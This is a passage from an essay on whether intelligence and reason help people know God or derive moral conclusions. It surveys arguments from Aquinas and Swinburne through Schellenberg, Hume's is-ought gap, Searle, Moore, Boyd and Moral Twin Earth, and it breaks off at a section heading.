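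One of Aquinas's proofs of God's existence begins with movement. A stone moves because a stick pushes it, and the stick moves because a hand pushes it. Aquinas argues that such a series can't consist only of things that pass on movement they have received, so something that nothing else moves must start it. Critics deny that the series needs a first member, and add that a first mover need not be good or care about anybody. Aquinas knew that this proof did not show that the first mover was good or caring, and he used further arguments to derive God's other attributes.

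He did not think that greater intelligence would uncover the rest. He says an angel's mind exceeds the ablest philosopher's by more than the philosopher's exceeds the simplest peasant's, yet even an angel cannot work out what God is in himself. People learn about God from the things he made, while angels learn from their own nature, which is nobler. But God made that nature too, and nothing he made fully matches him. Similarly, a footprint can show that someone walked by, but even the cleverest detective cannot learn from it what she was thinking.

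Aquinas adds that a peasant would be mad to call a philosopher's theories false because he could not understand them, and that anyone who rejected a revelation for the same reason would be even more foolish. This is fair, but people also need a way to tell a revelation from a mistake that is equally hard to understand. Aquinas points to miracles and to the many people, learned and simple, who joined a demanding religion while the authorities were persecuting it. These are historical claims, so people have to use ordinary reasoning to judge whether God has revealed anything.

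Even where reason can find the answer, Aquinas does not want people to depend on it, because most lack the ability, time or diligence. The few who succeed take many years, partly because the passions of youth distract them, and they mix errors with the truth. He repeats the point in *Whether, besides philosophy, any further doctrine is required?*, the opening article of his *Summa Theologiae*, where he says that everyone's salvation depends on this knowledge. A God who wanted to save everyone would be unlikely to make salvation depend on skill in metaphysics.

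In 1870, the First Vatican Council's *Dei Filius* made it Catholic teaching that human beings can know God with certainty from created things, by the natural power of reason. *Knowing God by reason alone* (Kerr, 2010) argues from the records of the debate that the bishops claimed less than many Catholics later supposed. The drafting committee refused to say that people could "demonstrate" God's existence and chose "know" as the milder word. When a bishop asked how a wild man in the woods could reason his way to God, the committee replied that it was describing a capacity of human nature that not every individual is in a position to use. It was not until 1910 that an oath for priests and seminary professors added that people could therefore also prove God's existence, by arguing from effects to their cause.

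The Anglican theologian Austin Farrer complained that the Catholic doctrine makes every well-informed atheist either stupid or dishonest. The complaint would be fair if the doctrine claimed a proof that any clear-headed person must accept. It has less force if the doctrine claims only that people have the capacity to know God through reason, since an atheist may never have been in a position to use it. But this weaker claim also gives little reason to expect intelligent people to come to believe in God.

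### Swinburne's probabilistic case

The Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne treats theism, the claim that God exists, as a very large scientific hypothesis and asks how probable the evidence makes it, rather than trying to prove it. *The Existence of God, 2d ed*, Golding's review of Swinburne's main book on the subject, lists the evidence: there is a universe, it is orderly, it contains conscious beings, people can provide for themselves and each other, there are reports of miracles, and many people seem to experience God. Swinburne thinks that each of these raises the probability of theism, though none is enough by itself.

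In *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, Jäger (2017) explains that Swinburne thinks everything except religious experience makes theism about as probable as not, and that religious experience then makes it more probable than not. This last step relies on what Swinburne calls the principle of credulity, according to which something that seems to be present probably is, unless we have a special reason to doubt it.

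Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, gives some possible numbers. Before any evidence, theism has a probability of 0.01, and the rival explanations of the universe together have about 0.0005. Theism's starting probability is low because it is most likely, in advance, that nothing would exist. It is still well above that of its rivals because Swinburne considers God a much simpler explanation than any of them. If God existed, the chance of a world like ours would be a half, while each rival explanation would make such a world certain. Multiplying gives 0.005 for theism and 0.00051 for the rivals, so the final probability of theism is about 91 per cent.

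The result depends almost entirely on the claim about simplicity. If the rivals together had also started at 0.01, theism would have ended at 33 per cent. Jäger finds the same sensitivity with other figures. He can raise the probability of theism from 50 to 99 per cent by reducing just one number, the probability that the evidence would exist and God would not, from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Swinburne says his values are only rough illustrations, but Jäger sees little independent argument for preferring the ones that suit Swinburne's conclusion.

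Golding doubts that simplicity makes a hypothesis more probable unless the hypothesis also leads to new tests, as good scientific ones do. He also suggests a stricter standard for religious experience, because people who want there to be a God might seem to experience one even if there is none. Jäger adds that an experience can't count against a rival explanation that predicts it. A woman who feels that God is present would expect the same feeling if there were no God and her brain were producing it, so the feeling gives her no new reason to reject that explanation.

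### Atheists who use the same method

*Papal Bayes?*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes a philosopher named Prevost who says that Swinburne believes in God, John Mackie does not, and they disagree about nothing else. This is an exaggeration, but an atheist can accept Swinburne's method and reach the opposite conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) sets out an argument by Paul Draper that compares theism with source physicalism, the view that the physical world came first and produced all minds. The opposite view, source idealism, is that something mental came first and produced the physical world. Draper thinks the two views start out equally probable because neither is more specific than the other. But theism is a very specific kind of source idealism. It adds that there was a single mind that was eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing and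 perfectly good, and each of these additions could be wrong. Theism therefore starts out far less probable than source physicalism and needs strong evidence to make up the difference.

Draper thinks that theists overestimate their evidence because they describe it too generally. The existence of consciousness may well favour theism, but consciousness also depends very heavily on the brain, which a physicalist would expect and someone who believes in a mind without a body would not. The existence of religious experience may favour theism too, but such experience comes almost entirely to people who already believe in God or have had a lot of contact with a theistic religion.

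Draper starts by treating source physicalism and source idealism as equally probable. Wilson (2018) argues in *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism* that Draper must do more to justify this assumption, given questions about what is fundamental.

The encyclopedia also compares theism with aesthetic deism, the hypothesis of a creator exactly like God except that he cares more about a good story than about anybody's welfare. Good stories need struggle and loss, so our world's mixture of good and evil is about what we would expect from him. Swinburne would object that this creator is more complicated than God, because an all-knowing being would automatically want to do what was best unless a bad desire interfered. That reasoning is very close to Socrates' claim that nobody knowingly does wrong. If externalists are right that a person can know what is good and not want to do it,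 Swinburne needs another reason to think an all-knowing creator would be good.

### How the same evidence affects different people

Suppose two people agree that some piece of evidence is ten times likelier if God exists than if he does not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities that Swinburne uses, tells each of them to multiply their odds by ten:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 10

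A sceptic who starts with a 1 per cent probability that God exists has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplied by 10, these become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 per cent. Someone who starts at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1, which become 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. The two agree about the evidence and have reasoned without a mistake, but the sceptic still thinks that God probably does not exist, while the other is fairly confident that he does.

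| Starting probability | After one such piece of evidence | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

More evidence will eventually bring them together, provided nobody starts at a probability of zero and each new piece is ten times more likely given the pieces before it, but there may not be enough evidence. Page (2015), in *Guest Post*, a physicist's defence of his Christian beliefs, says much the same about the resurrection of Jesus. He thinks the historical evidence can make theism highly probable for people who did not consider it too improbable to begin with, and that others will discount it.

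### What intelligence can do about starting probabilities

Intelligence can correct some starting probabilities, or priors. If a man thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Christianity is true and a 2 per cent chance that God exists, he has made a mistake, because Christianity can't be true unless God exists. An inventive person will also think of more hypotheses. Someone who had never considered aesthetic deism may have to lower their probability for theism once they think of it.

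Swinburne and Draper both reason skilfully about whether God exists, but they disagree because they have different ideas about what makes a hypothesis probable in advance. Swinburne looks mainly at how simple it is, while Draper looks at how little it claims and how well its parts fit together. The claim that God has unlimited power therefore seems simple to Swinburne but very large to Draper. Success in science gives some guidance about which theories to favour, but scientists can check their theories against new observations, and nobody has a comparable record of explaining why there is a world at all. Robert Aumann proved that people who share their priors cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, but his theorem does not apply to people whose priors differ.

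It can be just as hard to say how likely the evidence would be if God existed. How much suffering a perfectly good being would allow depends on what is good, so a disagreement about ethics can become a disagreement about God. Some theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge what God would allow. Climenhaga, in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, argues that if they are right, we also can't tell how probable God's existence is given the suffering we see, and we ought to be agnostic. This reply therefore answers the objection from suffering, but it also removes Swinburne's reason for saying that the world is what we would expect from God.

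### Pascal and Kierkegaard

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal helped found the theory of probability, but he did not expect arguments to bring many people to God. In the *Pensées* (1670), he complains that metaphysical proofs of God are so complicated that people believe them only while looking at them, and an hour later fear they have made a mistake. He thinks we know God through the heart, by which he means more than emotion, since he says we also know through the heart that space has three dimensions and that numbers go on forever. In his view, we have to take these first principles on trust before we can prove anything by reason.

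In his wager, Pascal argues that people should bet on God, since they risk little and may gain infinite happiness. His imaginary listener accepts this but finds that he still can't believe. Pascal tells him that his passions are the obstacle and that he should work on those instead of looking for more proofs. He advises him to take holy water and have masses said, as other people did before they believed.

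Pascal's advice might well work, but a man who prayed in a mosque for long enough might come to believe in Islam instead, so the method can't show whether a belief is true. His comparison with space and number is also weak, because people's hearts nearly all agree about those but not about religion.

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard thought that scholarship was the wrong kind of preparation for faith. In *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), published under a pseudonym, he argues that historical research about Jesus never gives more than an approximation, since there is always another document or objection. A person who waited for the scholars to finish would never decide, although his eternal happiness was at stake. For Kierkegaard, faith means committing oneself completely while the matter is still uncertain. He even says there is more truth in a pagan who prays with real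 passion to an idol than in a Christian who has the right idea of God and prays in a false spirit.

On Kierkegaard's account, a professor has no advantage over his cook, and he may be worse off because he can always find something else to look into. But people also commit themselves passionately to terrible beliefs, and Hare's fanatic is as committed as anyone could be. Kierkegaard could answer that he is describing what faith is, not offering a test for true doctrines. If so, someone who is ready to commit himself but does not know which religion to choose will have to look elsewhere for help.

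### Plantinga and Evans on awareness of God

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks that belief in God can be like a memory of having breakfast, which you don't infer from evidence such as crumbs. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he takes up John Calvin's idea that human beings have a natural sense of the divine, which may lead a person to believe in God when she looks at the night sky or feels guilty. Plantinga holds that a true belief is knowledge if she holds it firmly enough and it comes from faculties that aim at truth and are working properly in a suitable environment. If her belief in God is true and meets these conditions, she doesn't need an argument to know that God exists.

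Plantinga also thinks that sin has damaged this sense and made people inclined to resent God. In his view, intelligence does not repair the damage, and people need the Holy Spirit to do it.

He does not claim to have shown that any of this is true. He concludes only that if Christianity is true, Christians probably know that it is, so a critic can't call their belief irrational without first arguing that it is false. This is a good reply to critics who skip that step. But followers of another religion could describe a faculty that detects their own god and a defect that blinds everyone else. An outsider would have to look at the evidence to know which of them was right.

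C. Stephen Evans gives evidence a larger role in *Natural Signs and Knowledge of God* (2010). Drawing on Pascal, he proposes that if there is a God who wants people to know him freely, signs of God should be widely available, so that nobody needs unusual ability to notice them, and also easy to resist. His examples include wonder that the world exists at all, the appearance of purpose in nature, and the sense that morality binds us whatever we want. He thinks the famous arguments for God are attempts to put these signs into words, and that a sign may be a good one even if the argument based on it fails.

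If Evans is right, a clever person is better both at turning her wonder into an argument and at explaining it away. But a world full of resistible signs of God would look much like a world without God in which people tended to see purposes everywhere. Natural selection might explain why we feel bound by morality, as Street thinks, but Evans can reply that God may have used natural selection to give us that feeling. Which explanation seems better to a person will depend largely on how probable she already thought God was.

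### Buddhist accounts of insight

Buddhists also think study is not enough, although the insight they seek is not knowledge of a creator. Early texts distinguish three kinds of understanding, which come from hearing a teaching, thinking it through, and meditating. A person can learn in an afternoon the teaching that nothing lasts and that people have no permanent self, and still worry about losing her looks. Buddhists think long training in conduct and attention lets her observe her thoughts and feelings as they come and go, until she stops clinging to them.

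In one traditional story, a monk called Cūḷapanthaka is so slow that he can't memorise a single verse in four months. The Buddha gives him a clean cloth to rub. As it gets dirty, he sees that nothing lasts and becomes enlightened. Ānanda, who could recite the Buddha's discourses from memory, did not become enlightened until after the Buddha's death. Some Buddhists value study more. Monks of the Gelug school in Tibet spend many years on logic and debate, partly so that they will meditate on the right things.

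Other people can try these practices, which makes the Buddhist account easier to test than Plantinga's. If meditators cling less and suffer less, that is evidence for what Buddhists say about suffering. It is weaker evidence that there is no self, because teachers tell meditators what to look for as part of the training, and Christian contemplatives, who may train just as hard, tend to report meeting God.

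### Schellenberg's hiddenness argument

Evans and Plantinga try to explain why intelligent people can miss God. The Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg thinks that the existence of people who miss him through no fault of their own is evidence that he isn't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* (2016) gives his latest version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

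1. If God exists, he loves every person perfectly.
2. If he loves them perfectly, he is always open to a relationship with anyone capable of having one.
3. Nobody can take part in such a relationship without believing that God exists.
4. So if God exists, every capable person believes in him, unless she is resisting him.
5. But some capable people do not believe and are not resisting.
6. So God does not exist.

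Schellenberg adds that people can't believe something just by trying, so if God leaves a willing person without belief, he is shutting that person out. Schellenberg's examples of willing nonbelievers include honest seekers who remain agnostics, people who have lost their faith and would love to have it back, and members of cultures that never had the idea of a personal God.

Many theists reply that God may have a good reason to wait. A young man might want God only because he fears punishment or wants to please his parents, and a delay could give him time to find a better motive. Someone else might become complacent if she found God too easily. Schellenberg answers that God could bring about these improvements within the relationship. This seems right in many cases, since good parents can usually improve their children's characters without hiding from them. Theists can add that God may have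 reasons we don't know about, but then they face Climenhaga's objection.

Other replies dispute what love or a relationship requires. Some theologians think God is so far beyond human understanding that we can't call him loving in any sense we would recognise. That avoids the argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the way most believers pray. A more promising reply is that a relationship can begin with hope. A climber lost in fog may shout to a rescuer without believing anyone is there, and if somebody answers, the two have been in touch since her first shout. Schellenberg thinks that some willing people lack even hope, and that a loving God would in any case give them a firmer basis for a relationship.

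The remaining reply is that there are no willing nonbelievers. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards thought that everybody has enough light to know God, and that those who fail to believe suffer from "a dreadful stupidity of mind". He meant such things as prejudice against religion, fear of ridicule and too much respect for people in authority, not low intelligence. These faults can affect a clever person as easily as anyone else.

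### Whether anyone can check for resistance

Some resistance would be fairly easy to detect. Schellenberg says that a resister might investigate carelessly, avoid believers, or seek out friends who never think about God. Plenty of nonbelievers do none of these things, and some read theology, go to church and pray but still do not believe. Nonbelievers also differ in what they want. Thomas Nagel hopes that there is no God, whereas Schellenberg is an atheist partly because he takes the idea of a loving God so seriously.

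A believer may answer that the resistance is unconscious. But if the only sign of it is that the person still does not believe, then no nonbeliever could count as evidence against the theory. An atheist could just as easily say that all believers have an unconscious wish for a heavenly father. Finding that people who want God to exist are more likely to believe in him would not help much, since the theist would expect this because resistance blinds people, and the atheist because wishes mislead them. Surveys of belief among more and less intelligent people have a similar problem, since they do not show who is resisting.

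Stephen Maitzen found a better test by comparing whole countries. When he wrote in 2006, at least 95 per cent of people in Saudi Arabia were Muslims, while 95 per cent of people in Thailand were Buddhists, so at most 5 per cent of Thais believed in God. It is implausible that Thais are twenty times as likely as Saudis to be careless about the truth or resentful of God. General human sinfulness can't explain the difference either, because Saudis presumably have as much of it as Thais.

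Jason Marsh suggests that God may have known that certain people would reject him in this life whatever happened, and may have placed them where they would not hear about him until after death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, this comes close to calling whole peoples spiritually inferior. Max Baker-Hytch has a more plausible explanation. People have to rely on what others tell them, especially about matters they can't easily check, so religious beliefs will cluster in places. God might allow this because it makes people responsible for one another's knowledge, provided he does not condemn anyone for what they believed when they died. Unlike Marsh's explanation, this one doesn't depend on anyone being disposed to reject God. It implies that a brilliant Thai and a brilliant Saudi will probably disagree about God because each grew up among people who took a different answer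 for granted.

So observable resistance does not account for most unbelief, and if resistance shows itself only in unbelief, nobody can check for it without already accepting the theology behind it.

### Whether reason knows good and evil without revelation

Medieval Muslim theologians disagreed about whether people need revelation to know right from wrong. The Mu'tazilites, whose school began in Iraq in the eighth century, thought we can know by reason alone that injustice and lying are evil, and that revelation adds duties nobody could have worked out, such as when to pray. They pointed out that people who have never accepted a prophet still condemn injustice. They also argued that we can't trust a revelation unless we already know that lying is evil and that God does no evil, since otherwise he might be lying to us.

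Al-Ash'ari, who died around 935, left the Mu'tazilites and founded a rival school. The Ash'arites held that an act is evil only because God has forbidden it, so nobody can know it is evil without revelation. According to a traditional story, al-Ash'ari asked his Mu'tazilite teacher about three brothers, one of whom died pious, one wicked and one as a small child. The child complains that he had no chance to earn his pious brother's high place in paradise. If God replies that the child would have grown up to be wicked, the wicked brother will ask why God did not let him die in childhood too. The teacher had no answer, and the Ash'arites concluded that people should not judge God by human ideas of fairness.

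The Mu'tazilites also appealed to the case of a man who rescues a dying stranger without hoping for praise or reward. They said he must simply see that rescuing the stranger is good. Al-Ghazali, an Ash'arite who died in 1111, replied that the man imagines himself in the stranger's place and wants to relieve his own distress. Or the man may have always seen people praise rescuers, and so feel drawn to rescuing even when nobody is watching, just as someone bitten by a snake shrinks from a speckled rope. Like Street, al-Ghazali explains a moral judgement without supposing that it is true, but unlike her, he thinks revelation can then tell people what they should do.

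On lying, the Ash'arites answered that God's speech is true by its nature, not because lying would be wrong for him. They have more difficulty explaining why anyone ought to obey him. Al-Ghazali says that calling an act obligatory means that we will suffer serious harm if we don't do it, and God has warned us about hell. An intelligent person can follow this reasoning, but it appeals to her interests rather than her conscience. She also has to decide which revelation is genuine before she has any moral knowledge, so she could not reject a supposed prophet because he commanded cruelty. This seems a serious drawback, and most people who compare religions do use their moral judgement to help them choose.

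### The Euthyphro dilemma

Plato had raised the same problem more than a thousand years earlier. In his *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer and feels certain the gods approve. Socrates asks him whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Philosophers now usually ask whether God commands acts because they are right, or whether they are right because he commands them.

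If God commands acts because they are right, they would be right even if he had said nothing, and people may be able to discover this by reason alone. Religion could still help, since an all-knowing God would be an excellent adviser. If acts are right because God commands them, then cruelty would have been right if he had commanded it, and saying that he always does what is right would be little praise.

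Robert Adams, an American philosopher, tries to avoid this result by saying that only the commands of a *loving* God create obligations, so a command to be cruel would not create one. He holds that God himself is the standard of goodness and that other things, including love, are good because they resemble him. People can recognise good things without knowing this, just as they could recognise water before anyone knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

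If Adams is right that morality depends on God, an atheist could still find out by reflection that cruelty is wrong and be mistaken only about what makes it wrong. When Martin was religious, he could have consistently thought that euthanasia was wrong because God forbids it and that Ruth could see that it was wrong without believing in God. So even someone who thinks morality comes from God has to explain separately how people learn what is right.

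### Braithwaite on religious language

R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher of science, thought that religious statements do not describe anything. Like Ayer, he believed that no observation could test them, but he still thought they had a use. In *An Empiricist's View of the Nature of Religious Belief* (1955), he argues that a Christian who says that God is love is expressing her intention to live a loving life. A Buddhist may have the same intention, but the Christian thinks about different stories, which help her carry it out even if she does not believe them.

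On Braithwaite's account, knowledge can show someone how to live more lovingly, or that a story she relies on is making her less kind, but there is no further religious truth for her to discover. This may describe some churchgoers well, but it does not fit a father who prays for his sick daughter to recover and hopes that somebody is listening.

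## Whether moral conclusions can be derived from facts

When Martin was religious, he could have argued that God forbids killing, and that the doctor therefore ought not to do it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complains about this kind of "therefore". He says that every moral system he has read begins with claims about God or human affairs that use "is" or "is not", then moves without warning to claims that use "ought". He asks how an "ought" claim can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

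Taken strictly, this is a point about deduction. Factual premises alone do not entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Martin can complete his argument by adding the premise that people ought to obey God, but that premise also contains an "ought", and Ruth can ask what he derived it from.

Hume claims less here than many readers think. Pigden argues in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that Hume can't have meant to deny that moral words have definitions in factual terms, since he offers one himself. Hume defines a virtue as a quality of mind that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, so given that definition, we can infer what is virtuous from facts about spectators. Just before the famous passage, Hume makes the bolder claim that if we examine a murder from every side, we find no fact that we could call its vice until we notice our own disapproval. But a person can accept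 the point about deduction without accepting this claim, as did the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who firmly believed in moral facts.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended Hume's claim in a book of 1949 and attacked it in an article of 1960. One of his counterexamples begins with a fact about England:

1. The English drink tea.
2. So either the English drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

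The argument is valid, because an "either–or" claim is true whenever one of its parts is true. It is less clear whether the conclusion is a moral claim. If it is, Prior has derived a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, he can use it as a non-moral premise:

1. The English do not drink tea.
2. Either the English drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

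This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly moral. So whether or not we classify the "either–or" claim as moral, one of the two arguments derives a moral conclusion from non-moral premises.

Nobody could discover a duty this way. Suppose a woman believes the "either–or" claim only because she knows that the English drink tea. If she learns that they have given it up, she loses her reason for believing the claim, so she can't use it to conclude anything about New Zealanders.

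Another of Prior's examples is closer to how facts help people in practice. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Martin's rule against hastening death applies to ventilators in the same way, but he can conclude what to do only because he already accepts the rule.

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, points out that the first tea argument would be equally valid if it ended "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", although we can't learn anything about hedgehogs from facts about tea. He suggests ignoring any "ought" in a conclusion that we could replace with any other expression of the same grammatical type without making the argument invalid. He then proves that no other "ought" follows from premises without one. But in his proof he treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", and many logicians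 think "ought" has a logic of its own, as "all" and "not" do. They would say, for example, that if you ought to vote, it follows logically that you may.

### The barrier results

Russell and Restall (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, try to repair Hume's claim in a way that works even if "ought" has its own logic. They compare it with other claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that statements about the past never entail a statement about the future. Prior's trick works against these too, since "It rained yesterday" entails "Either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow". This hardly shows that we can deduce tomorrow's weather, so Russell and Restall conclude that such claims need more careful wording.

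One way to distinguish descriptive claims from normative ones is to imagine different moral standards. Of all the ways things could be, some are morally satisfactory, and something ought to happen if it happens in all of those. If the actual facts stay the same, a true descriptive claim stays true however we change which possibilities are satisfactory. A normative claim is one that, whenever it is true, we could make false by such a change or by adding new possibilities.

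Prior's "either–or" claim is neither descriptive nor normative on these definitions. If the English drink tea, the claim is true whatever the standards are, but if they don't, its truth depends on the standards. Prior assumed that the claim had to be descriptive or normative. Russell and Restall can therefore avoid his dilemma and prove, for a simple formal language, that no consistent set of descriptive claims entails a normative one.

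Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects that their result leaves out too much. "Every citizen ought to vote" is clearly a moral claim. But if there were no citizens, it would be true whatever the standards were, so it counts as neither descriptive nor normative, and the proof does not cover it. The formal language also cannot express possibility or necessity. Many philosophers think that people ought to do only what they can. If so, "The doctor cannot cure her" entails "It is not the case that the doctor ought to cure her", which looks like another step from fact to value.

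Gillian Russell deals with both problems in a later paper, *How to Prove Hume's Law*. She counts a claim as normative if, in at least one case, a change of standards alone would turn it from true to false. This covers both "Every citizen ought to vote" and Prior's "either–or" claim. Since the fact about tea entails Prior's claim, she has to allow an exception. Her theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee that the conclusion would be true whatever the standards were. The fact about tea guarantees this for Prior's conclusion, and the fact that the doctor can't cure the woman guarantees it for the conclusion that the doctor has no duty to cure her.

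Russell's exception to Hume's claim identifies what the counterexamples have in common, rather than simply exempting whatever refutes the claim. Any conclusion that follows from facts alone would hold under every set of moral standards, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Because Ruth and Martin disagree about which standards are right, no such conclusion will settle their dispute.

The theorem shows only that logic does not rule out different moral standards given the same facts, not that the standards really could have been different. It also gives no support to non-cognitivism. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that the same kind of barrier separates the past from the future, and nobody infers that claims about the future can't be true. People know a good deal about tomorrow without being able to deduce it from the past, so facts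 might similarly be good evidence for a moral conclusion without entailing it. Someone who thinks so would still have to explain why a fact supports one moral conclusion rather than another.

### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle tried to get from "is" to "ought" through the meaning of a word. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argues in five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
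2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

To get from Jones's words to a promise, Searle adds that anyone who says these words in the right conditions has promised, and that the conditions were right. For example, Jones and Smith were both conscious and spoke English, and Jones was not joking, acting in a play or under hypnosis. These all look like facts. Searle then says that to promise is by definition to place oneself under an obligation, which gives him the third line.

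The last two steps hold only if other things are equal, since Smith might have let Jones off. Searle says that this condition need not involve a value judgement, because it holds unless somebody actually has a reason to think that Jones need not pay, and often nobody does. If a critic still objects, Searle is willing to include the condition in the conclusion, since "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement.

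Sikora (1975) accepts that a promise creates an obligation but denies that we can establish on purely factual grounds that Jones has made one. A comparison with duelling helps to show why someone might take this view. Suppose that in some country, a gentleman's saying "I accept your challenge" means that he undertakes to fight a duel. We could copy Searle's argument and conclude that the gentleman ought to fight. Someone who thinks duelling is barbaric would answer that he has an obligation only according to the rules of duelling, and that these rules give him no reason to shoot anybody. Searle might say that the duty not to kill outweighs the duty to fight, but the critic denies that there is any duty to fight.

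Hare made much the same objection in 1964. He thought that we can derive a real obligation from Jones's words only if we accept the institution of promising, and that accepting it is a moral decision. Searle distinguishes asking whether we should have the institution from asking, within it, whether people ought to keep their promises. He thinks the second question is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. But a duellist could say the same about asking whether people ought to fight after accepting a challenge. Promising is a much better practice than duelling, but anyone who accepts one and rejects the other for that reason is relying on a value judgement. So Searle's derivation probably fails at the second or third line, depending on whether we think a "promise" involves a real obligation or only one according to the rules.

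Even a sound version of Searle's argument would help Ruth and Martin very little. If the doctor had once sworn never to give anybody a lethal drug, Searle could conclude that she ought to refuse, other things being equal. But Ruth thinks other things are not equal, because the woman is in pain and has steadily wished to die, and Searle agrees that resolving such a conflict requires an evaluation.

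### Words that describe and evaluate

Some words, such as "cruel", "rude" and "brave", seem to describe an act and evaluate it at the same time. Philosophers say these words express thick concepts. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), Philippa Foot used "rude" to argue against Hume's gap. The word expresses disapproval, but people can't apply it to just anything they dislike. Roughly, behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Foot argued that someone who agrees that a guest caused offence in this way can't consistently deny that the guest's behaviour was rude, and so has to accept an evaluation because of the facts.

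Hare thought that words like "rude" have two separable parts, a description of someone's behaviour and the speaker's disapproval of it, so a person who does not disapprove can accept the description and avoid the word. Many atheists treat "blasphemous" this way. They know which jokes believers will call blasphemous, but they don't think this counts against the jokes.

Hilary Putnam denied that we can separate the meaning of "cruel" into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he considers the suggestion that the descriptive part is just "causing great suffering". Surgeons caused great suffering before anaesthetics, but they were not normally cruel. And someone might cruelly lead a gifted young person into a life of dissipation without causing any obvious pain. Putnam thinks, as McDowell does, that we can't say what cruel acts have in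 common without using our sense of what is wrong with them. Yet historians use the word to report facts and explain events, as when they say that a king's cruelty led to a rebellion.

Putnam's examples make it hard to believe that we can sort everything we know into facts and values. But they also count against Foot, because if people need a moral outlook to recognise cruelty, someone who lacks that outlook can't deduce that an act was cruel from the facts he does accept. Moving from "cruel" to "wrong" also takes a further step. Martin might agree that it is cruel to let the woman suffer and still think that the doctor must not kill her.

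### Moore's open question and the example of water

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that goodness is not a natural property. He considered the proposal that "good" means "pleasant", among others. Someone who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, whereas nobody who understands "bachelor" needs to ask whether bachelors are married. Moore thought the question would stay open for any other natural property too. He concluded that "good" names a simple property unlike any that scientists study.

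Moore's open-question test is unreliable even for meanings, since a correct definition may be so complicated that people doubt it. A bigger problem is that Moore infers what a word names from what it means. Two hundred and fifty years ago, people who understood the word "water" could have wondered whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen. The words "water" and "H2O" do not mean the same, but chemists found that they name the same substance. So "good" might name a natural property even if the word's definition doesn't identify which one.

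Richard Boyd developed this idea in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He holds that a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, meaning that people's contact with that property tends to make what they say about it more accurate over time. Gold regulates the use of "gold" because assayers and jewellers keep finding out which lumps are not gold. Boyd suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, along with whatever helps these goods support one another. People learn about these goods partly by experiment, such as by trying out new kinds of family or government.

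If Boyd is right, well-informed people have an advantage in ethics, as they do in medicine. His account assumes that people's early moral beliefs were accurate enough to improve on, and Street would say that we have no reason to believe this if moral facts are independent of us. Still, Boyd shows that Moore's question can have an answer even if it stays open for everyone who understands it.

### Moral Twin Earth

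Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered Boyd with a story based on one of Putnam's. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is a compound other than H2O. The people there use the word "water" for their own liquid, so when they say "Water is not H2O", they do not contradict a visitor from Earth who says that it is.

In 1991, Horgan and Timmons described Moral Twin Earth. Suppose the property that regulates our use of "right" is producing the best results. The people of Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and the property that regulates their use of "right" is conforming to certain duties. A visitor from Earth says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a native says it isn't. If Boyd is correct, they are talking about different properties and both statements can be true, as with the two people talking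 about water. But it seems obvious that they disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not work the way "water" does.

The problem may also arise on Earth. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, argues that when people disagree about fundamental moral questions, we have excellent reason to doubt that they are referring to the same property. Perhaps relief of suffering regulates Ruth's use of "permissible" and respect for life regulates Martin's. If so, both might be right about the doctor, though neither would accept that.

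A naturalist can reply that people sometimes disagree without contradicting each other. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that many disputes are about how to use a word. Two sports fans may know all about a champion racehorse and still argue about whether it was an athlete. Even if they mean different things by "athlete", they have a real disagreement, perhaps about which champions deserve a certain kind of honour. The visitor and the native could also disagree about what to do, even if both use "right" correctly. This is close to what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude.

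The reply explains why the two seem to disagree, but it makes Boyd's realism much less useful to anyone who hopes that knowledge will settle moral disputes. The visitor and the native could find out exactly which property each was talking about and still argue over whether to kill the one to save the five. A naturalist who wants a single answer would have to show that their words refer to the same property after all, for instance because both peoples would apply "right" to the same acts if they knew more. Horgan and Timmons designed their story so that the two peoples would not come to agree in this way, but it is harder to say whether human beings would.

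### Supervenience and Jackson's argument

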